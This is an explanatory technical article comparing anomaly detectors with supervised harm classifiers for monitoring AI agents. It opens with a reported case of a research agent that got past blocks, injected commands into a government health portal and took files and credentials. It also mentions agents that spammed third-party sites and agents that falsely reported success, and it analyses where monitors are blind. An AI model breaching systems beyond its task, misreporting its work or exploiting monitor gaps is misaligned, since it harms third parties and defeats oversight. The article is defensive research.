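# Anomaly detection versus supervised harm classification for catching unforeseen AI agent failures

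## Background: agents, monitors and two ways to learn what failure looks like

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing the web, running code and calling other software, and using the results to choose its next step. Agents sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for or anticipated. Developers therefore use monitors, which check what an agent does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A monitor can learn what counts as wrong from data in two main ways. Anomaly detection learns from examples of normal work and flags whatever departs from them. Supervised harm classification learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and developers hope it will also recognize kinds of harm that the labelled examples don't cover.

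### The Medicare portal breach

An incident from June 2026 shows what such a monitor has to catch. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the outline. OpenAI's research team had assigned an internal model to research public spending on medicines online. The agent ran into repeated blocks, tried other routes, and eventually got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with aggregate figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. It read non-public files there and wrote files to the internal server. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said "It wasn't asked to" in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

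The details took months to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the breach at around four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency. At the portal it discovered that it could slip commands to the server through the page where the public requests reports, with no account or password. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. (Other incidents that year surfaced just as slowly, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported.)

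In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, the company was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Even people who had the record and weeks to read it changed their account of what one agent had done, and a monitor has to judge an agent's actions in less time.

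Suppose somebody had wanted a monitor in place on 17 June. What could they have taught it?

They could have used labelled harms. Attackers have long broken into servers by slipping commands through web forms, so many such attacks are on record. But in most of those records, the attacker intended to attack from the start. This run began as a request for spending figures, and much of it must have looked like ordinary research, so a classifier trained on the recorded attacks might or might not recognise it.

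They could instead have trained a detector on normal runs, of which OpenAI had billions. Web research rarely involves writing files to somebody else's server, so the end of the run should stand out. The steps just before it are harder to detect, because agents often meet blocked pages and a competent researcher would also try another route. A worse problem is that nobody had checked that those billions of runs were normal. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past activity led it to notify dozens of third parties. A detector trained on those runs would therefore have treated some break-ins as normal.

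### What an agent leaves behind for a monitor to read

A run (also called a trajectory) is the full record of one agent task: the instructions, any visible reasoning, the actions, the tool results, and the final output. A monitor reads runs, or the model's internal activity during them. How much a monitor can achieve depends partly on the agent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

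That evidence comes in three forms, all of which appear in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Actions are the agent's tool calls and outputs, such as web requests, shell commands and emails. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself as it works toward an action. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Nobody can read activations directly, so engineers train a small classifier on them, often a linear one, called a probe. Only whoever hosts the model has access to its activations. A company that rents an agent from a developer will usually see the actions and at best some of the reasoning.

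*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. In the Medicare case, the actions would show a string of odd requests to a server, while the chain of thought might have shown a plan to get around a refusal.

It would be unwise to rely on that alone, though. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models to track the properties that oversight depends on. They found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. Part of the cause, according to OpenAI, is that better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect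 proxies for monitorability, but both suggest that it is declining.

Agents also have more ways to go wrong than chatbots do. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent acts directly, so its mistakes have already taken effect by the time anyone reads about them. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, ties the danger to the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do). Summarizing a document is low-stakes and easy to redo, unlike transferring money, deleting a database or sending an email. Memory that lasts across sessions and a free choice of tools make failures subtler, and an early error can compound over later steps.

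An agent that calls one of 20 tools at each of 10 steps has 20^10 possible sequences of calls, or about ten trillion, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Most of these sequences are pointless and few are dangerous, but no team will review them all beforehand to make a complete list of the dangerous ones.

### Two kinds of training data

The two approaches differ first in their training data. A one-class detector is an anomaly detector fitted only to examples assumed to be normal. Its builders give it no harmful examples and no notion of harm. It scores each new run by how far that run departs from the normal examples. A harm classifier is a model trained on both harmful and harmless examples to tell them apart.

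For a run x, a one-class detector in effect estimates p(x | normal), the probability of seeing such a run among normal ones, and flags runs with low values. Many detectors use a distance instead of a probability for the same purpose. A harm classifier estimates p(harmful | x), the probability that the run is harmful, and flags runs with high values. People want the second quantity, but the classifier's estimate is supported only where there are labelled examples. For a run that resembles none of them, the classifier still returns a probability, sometimes one close to 0 or 1, but it is an extrapolation.

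Many deployed monitors also include an LLM judge, a language model that receives written instructions and a run and decides whether the run breaks them. Monitors often stack several components. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and then humans. A judge needs no labelled runs, but it is more like the harm classifier than the one-class detector, since somebody still has to think of the harm and write a rule against it. Its one advantage over a small classifier is that it learned something in its own training about what people consider wrong, so it may flag behaviour that its rules leave out.

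An unforeseen failure is a harmful behaviour of a kind not covered by the monitor's training labels or written rules. The same break-in can therefore be unforeseen for one company's monitor but covered by another's.

### Unusual, out-of-distribution, harmful

People use these words almost interchangeably, and a lot of confusion about anomaly detection comes from there.

A run is unusual if runs like it are rare in the data the detector learned from. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or population than that data. A run can be one without the other. Suppose a detector is fitted to the runs of one accounting firm. Once a year, an agent at that firm files a correction to an old tax return. That run is unusual, but it comes from the same population as the rest. Then a second accounting firm signs up, and its agents do nearly what the first firm's agents do. Their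 runs are OOD, but the detector will score most of them as ordinary.

Whether a run is harmful depends on its effects, and on whether anyone authorised them. No count of similar runs will settle it. That leaves four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | An agent downloads a public spreadsheet of medicine spending and summarises it. | An agent pays a forged invoice exactly as it pays forty genuine ones a week. |
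| Unusual | An agent uses a newly installed translation tool for the first time. | An agent on a web research task runs commands on a government server and writes files there. |

A one-class detector sorts runs by whether they are familiar, but the person who answers its alarms cares whether they are harmful. The detector is useful to the extent that harmful runs are concentrated among the unfamiliar ones. It misses the forged invoice, which is harmful but looks familiar, and raises a false alarm on the translation tool, which is harmless but new to the detector. This second case is called benign novelty.

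The word "new" needs the same care. The translation tool is a new task or a new way of doing one, and a good monitor should let it pass. The Medicare breach looks like a new form of a known harm. Security teams have dealt with unauthorised computer access for decades, but a research assistant that does it because a website refused a request is new. Sometimes the kind of harm is also new. OpenAI's models posted material on third-party websites, which could alter information there and leave the owners to clean it up. The company coined the term "agent spam" for this behaviour and, in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, places it outside traditional security categories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* refers more generally to "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated".

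Whether a failure counts as a new form of a known harm or a new kind of harm depends on how broadly the labels are worded. The Medicare run fits the label "unauthorised access" but not "external attacker injects commands into our database". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident", which is a fair description of who did it and why, but less so of what happened to the server. Research showing that a classifier catches new forms of familiar harms is meaningful, but it demonstrates a much weaker ability than catching kinds of harm that were absent from the classifier's training.

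### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor gives every run a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. At one threshold, a monitor might flag 80 of the 100 failures in a test set and 200 of the 10,000 harmless runs. Its true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of failures that it flags, here 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the monitor might then catch 95 failures but raise 1,500 false alarms. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are failures, but the number of false alarms per failure caught does.

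To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless run. Here there are 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 such pairs, so if the failure scores higher in 960,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

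A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose a second monitor scores 500 harmless runs above every failure and the remaining 9,500 below every failure. It misranks 500 × 100 = 50,000 of the million pairs, so its AUROC is 0.95, nearly the same as the first monitor's. But with its threshold again set to allow 200 false alarms, it catches no failures, because all 200 alarms go to harmless runs. An anomaly detector could realistically produce these scores if 5% of the harmless runs used a new tool that made them look stranger than the failures.

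### Where the two approaches come from

Researchers applied anomaly detection to computer security before they applied it to AI agents. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed building statistical profiles of how each user normally behaves on a system and treating departures from a profile as signs of a break-in. This could catch attacks nobody had seen before. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues gave the idea one of its standard machine-learning forms, the one-class support vector machine. It looks for a region that holds most of the data, which is easier than estimating how probable every possible case is. It maps the training examples into a space where a chosen function measures their similarity, then finds the boundary that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. A new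 case that lands on the origin's side counts as an anomaly. The user sets a number, ν, which caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the region. With ν = 0.01 and 10,000 normal runs, at most 100 may fall outside, whether or not they did any harm.

Even so, security teams mostly avoided anomaly detection. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers had studied it extensively, but almost all the intrusion detectors in real use worked from descriptions of known attacks. They attributed this to the difficulty of the task rather than to weak algorithms. Machine learning, they argued, is good at finding more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has to find something it has no examples of. Errors also matter more in security than in most uses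 of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that "normal" is hard to define. And an alarm shows only that something is different, so the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised builders to keep the scope narrow by choosing a particular kind of attack in a particular setting and working out why a detector should be able to see it there. That advice is hard to follow for an agent that takes on whatever tasks its users give it.

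## Working out which failures each approach can catch in principle

Builders can use probability theory to work out much of what Sommer and Paxson asked of them for anomaly detection and supervised harm classification. They can also use it to identify failures that one approach or the other will miss no matter how much data they collect.

Suppose a monitor turns each run into a list of numbers, x. Let p(x) be the density of normal runs at x, meaning how concentrated they are around that point. Let k(x) be the density of known, labeled harms, and q(x) the density of a new harm that nobody has seen yet.

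### The best possible test

If the operators knew q and would tolerate false alarms on 5% of normal runs, they could work out which runs to flag to catch the most new harm. Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches harm in proportion to q(x), so they should start where q(x)/p(x) is highest and work down until false alarms reach 5%. Any other choice with the same false alarm rate gives up a region with a better ratio for one with a worse ratio. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, and statisticians call q(x)/p(x) the likelihood ratio. Ranking runs by this ratio catches the most harm at every false positive rate, so it also gives the highest AUROC possible for that p and q, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative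 Models*.

Since nobody does know q, each approach uses a substitute.

A harm classifier uses k. If a share π of its training examples are harmful, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a run is harmful:

p(harmful | x) / p(harmless | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × k(x) / p(x)

The first factor is the same for every run, so a well-trained classifier ranks runs by k(x)/p(x), which is the best possible test for the known harms. How well it detects the new harm depends on how much q resembles k.

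A density-based one-class detector flags runs where p(x) is low, so it ranks them by 1/p(x). This would be the best test if q(x) were the same constant everywhere, that is, if new harms were spread evenly over every possible run. (In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh credit this reading to Christopher Bishop.)

A detector built without harmful examples still makes an assumption about harm. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes its detector, which is fit only to safe text, as "making no assumptions about the form of adversarial inputs". The detector needs no examples of attacks, which is a real advantage, but the choice of score still favours some kinds of harm over others, even if the builder doesn't intend it. Any positive, bounded score s(x) is the best possible test for a harm whose density is proportional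 to s(x)p(x), and a worse test for most others.

### A worked example

Suppose the monitor summarises each run as two numbers: x₁, how much the agent probes other people's servers, and x₂, how much data it writes. Both are scaled so that normal runs form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud centred at (0,0), with unit variance in each direction and no correlation. Known harms form a cloud of the same shape centred at (3,0), so on average they involve much more probing than normal runs but the same amount of writing. The other clouds below also have this shape unless stated otherwise.

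For the classifier, the ratio works out as

k(x)/p(x) = exp(−[(x₁ − 3)² + x₂²]/2) / exp(−[x₁² + x₂²]/2) = exp(3x₁ − 4.5)

The x₂ terms cancel, so the classifier ranks runs by x₁ alone. The threshold is 1.645, because 5% of normal runs have x₁ above that value. Known harms have a mean x₁ of 3, so the share of them above the threshold is Φ(3 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355), or 91%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

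The one-class detector ranks runs by their squared distance from the centre, r² = x₁² + x₂². The share of normal runs with r² above t is exp(−t/2), which equals 5% at t = 5.99, so the detector flags everything outside a circle of radius 2.45. For clouds centred elsewhere, r² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which gives a catch rate of 77% for known harms. This is necessarily lower than the classifier's rate, because the classifier is the best test for these harms.

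Now a new harm appears at (0,4). The agents probe no more than usual but write far more, perhaps flooding public websites with posts. Their x₁ values match those of normal runs, so the classifier catches only 5% of them, which is its false alarm rate. The distance detector catches 96%. A test designed for this harm would rank runs by x₂ and catch 99%, so the detector comes very close to the optimum without any examples of the harm.

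Then a customer introduces a harmless read-only task, centred at (0,−4), where agents write far less than usual. The classifier flags 5% of these runs and the distance detector 96%. The two groups are equally far from the centre, and distance is all that the detector measures. (The test that ranks by x₂ would flag about eight of these runs in a billion.)

Finally, suppose some agents pay forged invoices, and the two measurements have the same distribution in those runs as in normal runs, centred at (0,0). Both detectors catch 5% of them. Since q = p, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, so no test on these two numbers can do better than chance. More training data won't help. Detecting these runs requires another measurement that differs between the two groups, such as whether the supplier exists.

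| Group of runs | Classifier flags | Distance detector flags, 2 dimensions | Distance detector flags, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm at (3,0) | 91% | 77% | 16% |
| New harm at (0,4) | 5% | 96% | 29% |
| Harmless new task at (0,−4) | 5% | 96% | 29% |
| Harm at (0,0) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The example so far puts the classifier at a disadvantage because the new harm lies at a right angle to the old one. In this picture, whether a harm classifier generalises depends on that angle. If a new harm's centre is at distance d, and its direction makes an angle θ with that of the known harms, the classifier catches a share Φ(d cos θ − 1.645). With d = 4, that is 99% at 0°, 88% at 45°, 64% at 60° and 5% at 90°. At 180°, where the harmful agents probe much less than usual, it is practically zero. The distance detector catches 96% at every angle, so the classifier does better only on new harms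 within about 33° of the known ones.

### Adding measurements that don't matter

A monitor that reads text or activations works with hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can add 98 measurements to the example, each of which varies among normal runs just as the first two do but is unrelated to any of the harms.

The squared distance r² is now a sum of 100 squares. Among normal runs it averages 100 with a standard deviation of √200 ≈ 14.1, compared with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in two dimensions. The new harm at distance 4 raises the average r² by 4² = 16 in both cases, which is eight standard deviations in two dimensions but only 1.1 in 100 dimensions.

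The threshold that allows 5% false alarms moves to r² = 124.3. The new harm's r² averages 116 with a standard deviation of √(2 × (100 + 2 × 16)) = 16.2, so the threshold is about half a standard deviation above that average. About 29% of the new harm lies beyond the threshold, close to the 30% that a normal approximation gives. For the detector to catch 96% again, the harm would have to lie about 7.6 from the centre instead of 4.

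The extra measurements don't affect the ideal classifier, because they cancel out of k(x)/p(x) just as x₂ did. A real classifier does somewhat worse, because it has to learn from limited examples that they are irrelevant. The ideal classifier now beats the distance detector on new harms within about 74° of the known ones, up from 33°. But in 100 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, with an angle between 80° and 100° about nine times in ten. So the classifier gains only when the new harm has something in common with the known ones.

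Real data can behave much like this Gaussian. Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 safe prompts lay from their average in a 1,024-dimensional text embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning). The distances closely followed the distribution that a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian would produce. With that many dimensions, a plain distance detector would catch only about 10% of the harm at distance 4. Actual harms may shift many dimensions at once, though, which would make them easier to detect.

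Dropping irrelevant measurements can improve detection, but knowing which to drop requires some idea of q. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how much this could help, using four neural networks that classify photographs. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the training data after allowing for how much that data varies in each direction. When they used the foreign images themselves to find the most helpful directions and kept only those, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that were best for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others.

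Dropping too many features can make anomalies harder to detect. Li and colleagues also trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. As a compromise, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) scores inputs on a small set of sparse features.

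### What normal data alone can't teach

Zhang and colleagues proved that no score, however clever, works against every new distribution, even if its builder knows p perfectly. A score gives each run a single number, and many different runs share the same number, so an adversary or chance can change which harmful runs occur without changing the distribution of scores. In the two-dimensional example, harmful runs could all lie on the line running right from (0,0) while their distances from the centre follow the same distribution as those of normal runs. The distance detector would then catch exactly 5% of them, the classifier would catch 26%, and a test built for that line would catch them all.

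A detector may still work against a limited range of harms. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method can learn to detect foreign data from normal examples alone. They considered sets of possible worlds, each pairing a normal distribution with a foreign one. Detection is learnable over a set if some method's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of normal examples grows, at a rate that holds for every world in the set. The error counts both misses and false alarms.

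If the set includes all possible worlds, detection isn't learnable with any non-trivial class of detectors. The main obstacle is overlap, where some runs could come from either distribution, as with the forged invoices.

Even when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) and some detector in it classifies infinitely many different inputs as normal. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

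An agent's run is a text of limited length, so the number of possible runs is finite, but this helps little. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the finite case, a one-class learner needs a class containing almost every possible way of dividing inputs into normal and foreign. With trillions of possible tool-call sequences, that class is enormous. The paper also proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose a threshold.

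In narrower problems, if only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that, for each normal distribution, a single detector can come close to the best false alarm rate and also to the best miss rate against every foreign distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that builders shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

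Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, later used a weaker definition of learnability. It lets the number of examples a method needs depend on the distributions of normal and foreign cases, so nobody can state the number in advance. Even then, detection can be impossible if the only assumption is that the two distributions don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of some known width τ always separates normal from foreign cases. The method accepts a run if it lies within τ of some normal run in the collection, and flags it otherwise. Garov and Chaudhuri also got positive results without a fixed gap, provided that one of the two densities changes smoothly.

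This answers part of the pessimism, since it explains how detectors can do well on benchmarks where the foreign data is clearly different. It is less reassuring about agents, because the method needs normal runs to fill only a tiny part of the space. Covering a square of side 10 with cells of side 1 takes 100 cells, but covering a 100-dimensional cube of the same side takes 10^100. These theorems are also all about detecting data that is foreign rather than harmful, so a detector that flags every run of the harmless read-only task makes no mistake by their definition.

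### When the density itself misleads

The calculations above assumed that the detector has the right p. In practice its builders must estimate p, and in 2018 researchers found that the estimate can go wrong in a strange way.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that computes an exact density for each image. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density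 of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models made no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so those images land near the middle of the distribution, where density is high. The researchers could raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer. The same thing can happen in the Gaussian example. Suppose harmful agents repeat one bland action, so that their runs form a tight cloud at (0,0) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance detector flags about six in a million of these runs, compared with five in a hundred normal runs.

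One response was to treat suspiciously high density as a warning too. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and this test caught several of the hard cases. In 100 dimensions, about 95% of normal runs have r² between 74 and 130, while the bland, repetitive runs average 25, so a detector that flags both extremes catches practically all of the repetitive runs. But if half of its allowed false alarms are used on the low end, its catch rate for the harm at distance 4 drops from 29% to about 20%.

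Zhang and colleagues doubted that images of house numbers have any density under CIFAR-10's true distribution. Nobody would expect to draw one from it, even after infinitely many tries, so they argued that the true density should be zero and the models' estimates are wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already pointed to a source of such errors. Flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar across many kinds of images.

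*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason why the models assign such high density to house numbers but never generate them. A region can have very high density and still contain very little probability if it is thin enough. For example, a three-dimensional model might put 99.9% of its probability in a flat sheet and 0.1% in a thread of the same thickness, with the sheet 10,000 times as long and wide as it is thick and the thread 10,000 times as long as it is thick. At its centre, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. The paper's detection method therefore also estimates how many directions the data extends in around each point, and treats an image as familiar only if both this number and the density are high. On images, the method matched or beat the best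 detectors built on the same kinds of models.

Neither helps with Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on how the data are represented, which applies even when the model is perfect. Suppose the logarithm of a run's duration in minutes follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, a run of eight seconds is about two standard deviations below average, and its density is about a seventh of that of a typical one-minute run. Measured in plain minutes, the two runs have about the same density, because short runs are packed more closely together on that scale. A detector using the logarithmic scale would therefore rate the eight-second run as more suspicious than the one-minute run, while a detector using minutes would rate the same two runs about equally. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change of representation can make every point equally dense,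 or reverse the order in which a detector ranks them.

The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem because changing the representation multiplies q(x) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour scoring runs against an explicit background density instead of the hidden uniform one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that such ratios are a principled method and not just a patch for bad density models. But someone has to specify the background density, which amounts to guessing q.

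Even a crude guess about how harmful runs differ from normal ones can improve a detector considerably. Suppose the builder of the two-dimensional detector believes that harmful agents write more than average, never less, and so spreads the background evenly over only the upper half of the plane. With the same 5% false positive rate, the detector now flags runs in that half beyond a radius of 2.15. It catches 98% of the new harm at (0,4), up from 96%, and its false alarm rate on the read-only task falls from 96% to about one in a million. But if the next harm is agents that stop writing required logs, and it lies at (0,−4), the detector will miss almost all of it.

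## Learning what normal agent runs look like

The builder of a one-class detector first gathers normal runs. Deciding which runs count as normal can be harder than fitting the model. The builder then turns each run (or each step of a run) into a list of numbers, fits a model to those lists, and scores new runs by how badly they fit. To set an alarm threshold, the builder scores some normal runs not used for fitting and picks, say, the score that 5% of them exceed.

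### Choosing runs to call normal

A builder can learn what normal looks like from successful runs, but the agent's own word isn't enough to identify them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database to see whether the agent did the task. The agent failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those it announced success, for example by describing a refund that never happened. If a builder kept every run that ended with a claim of success, at least 7% of the "normal" set would be failures (616 against at most 8,146 real successes). LLM judges don't reliably catch these failures either. Across five judges and five ways of prompting them, none got an AUROC above 0.65, largely because they treated confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done.

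Checking the database is better, but it only shows whether the task got done. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 audit the runs of three agents on the closely related τ-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes included a violation, such as an invented policy, a made-up detail or an action that the company's rules forbid. Many of these violations would do little harm, but a detector fitted to such runs learns to treat rule-breaking as normal. A success filter can also let in seriously harmful runs. It would have counted the Medicare agent's run as normal if the agent had returned the spending figures.

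The drawback of strict filtering is that few runs pass. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, kept only runs whose success the database confirmed, which left 64 of 660. All 64 came from one model family because the other families they tried succeeded too rarely on τ-bench to provide a reference.

### Turning a run into numbers

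Counts and timings require the fewest resources to collect. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors systems in which several agents work together, recording 35 features each time an agent does its part. These include how long the agent took, how much text it read and wrote, how many different tools it used, how many tool calls failed and how often it repeated an action. Such features don't capture content, so a monitor that used only them would miss an agent that pays a forged invoice.

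Text embeddings capture some of the content, and activations capture something of the model's state as it decides what to do. Naagarajan and Streif compared them on the same runs, scoring each run by its distance from the successful ones. Activations gave an AUROC of 0.787 and text embeddings 0.551. Counting steps gave 0.716 because failing runs tended to be longer, so a detector that can't beat a step count hasn't learned much. The text score also depended on which model played the customer. It was 0.805 with GPT-4o but 0.547 with an open model, while the activation score hardly changed.

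### Four scoring rules

Let x be the numbers for a new run or step, and let x₁, …, xₙ be those for the normal examples. The normal examples have mean μ and covariance matrix C, where C records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

| Rule | Anomaly score | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)] | Normal data form one roughly elliptical cloud, and there are many more examples than dimensions |
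| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its k-th nearest normal example | There are several separate kinds of normal work, and the examples are clean |
| One-class support vector machine | ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | The normal region has an irregular shape, and a few examples may be bad |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − D(E(x))‖² | The numbers depend heavily on one another, as successive steps of a run do |

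In the support vector machine, the exponential measures how similar x is to each normal example, γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and fitting determines the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ. A positive score means that x is outside the region. For reconstruction error, an encoder E compresses x into fewer numbers and a decoder D reconstructs x from them. Because E and D are trained only on normal data, they should reconstruct unfamiliar data badly, but this is not guaranteed.

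Mahalanobis distance is a common starting point. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in robots, recommends it as a default because it is simple and needs no extra training. But Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal runs form a single cluster, and it can miss anomalies when they don't. Suppose half of an agent's normal runs use about 10 tool calls and half about 40, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The overall mean is 25 and the overall standard deviation is about 15. A run with 25 calls is unlike any normal run, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, while ordinary runs score about 1. A nearest-neighbour score would be high for this run, because the closest normal runs are about nine calls away.

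Activations bring a different problem. With thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen trusted runs, C has no inverse, so nobody can compute the distance as written. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ignore correlations and use only the standard deviation σ of each activation. If h is the list of d activations at a step, the score is

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Dividing by √d gives typical steps a score of about 1, regardless of model size. Each run then gets the score of its worst step.

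### Why one bad step disappears in an average

The alternative is to average a run's step vectors into a single vector, whatever the run's length, and score that. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried this on 1,836 runs, 836 of which GPT-5 had spoiled by inserting one to three wrong steps. A one-class support vector machine flagged 71% of the spoiled runs, but only 45% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct about as often, since about 46% of the runs were spoiled.

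Averaging over a run can hide a single bad step. For example, a run might have 36 steps and one measurement that varies independently from step to step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal work. If one bad step raises that step's measurement by 4, the run's average rises by only 4/36, or 0.11, while the averages of normal runs have a standard deviation of 1/√36, or 0.17. At a 5% false positive rate, a test on the average catches 16% of runs with one such step. A test on the highest single step catches 85%, even though it needs a stricter threshold (2.98 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.645) because each run has 36 chances to exceed it.

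Averaging the steps' scores sometimes works better than taking the worst one. If every step is off by 0.5, as it might be when an agent slowly drifts from its task, the average catches 91% of runs and the maximum catches 21%. On most of their datasets, Naagarajan and Streif found that the maximum wasn't the best way to combine steps.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses a running total that can catch both patterns. A small network predicts each step from the ones before it, and the standardised prediction error zₜ feeds the total:

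Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

The allowance κ pulls the total back towards zero during normal work, while a large error or a long series of small ones pushes it up. Dubey keeps separate totals for the text of a step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and data about its actions, then bases the alarm on the highest. Uncertainty takes up only 4 of the 43 numbers, so, as with steps, averaging over all of them would hide it.

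### Failures hidden in the normal set

Some failures will get into the training data whatever the builder does. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe the result as a mixture. If a share ε of the training runs are failures with density q, the detector learns

(1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)

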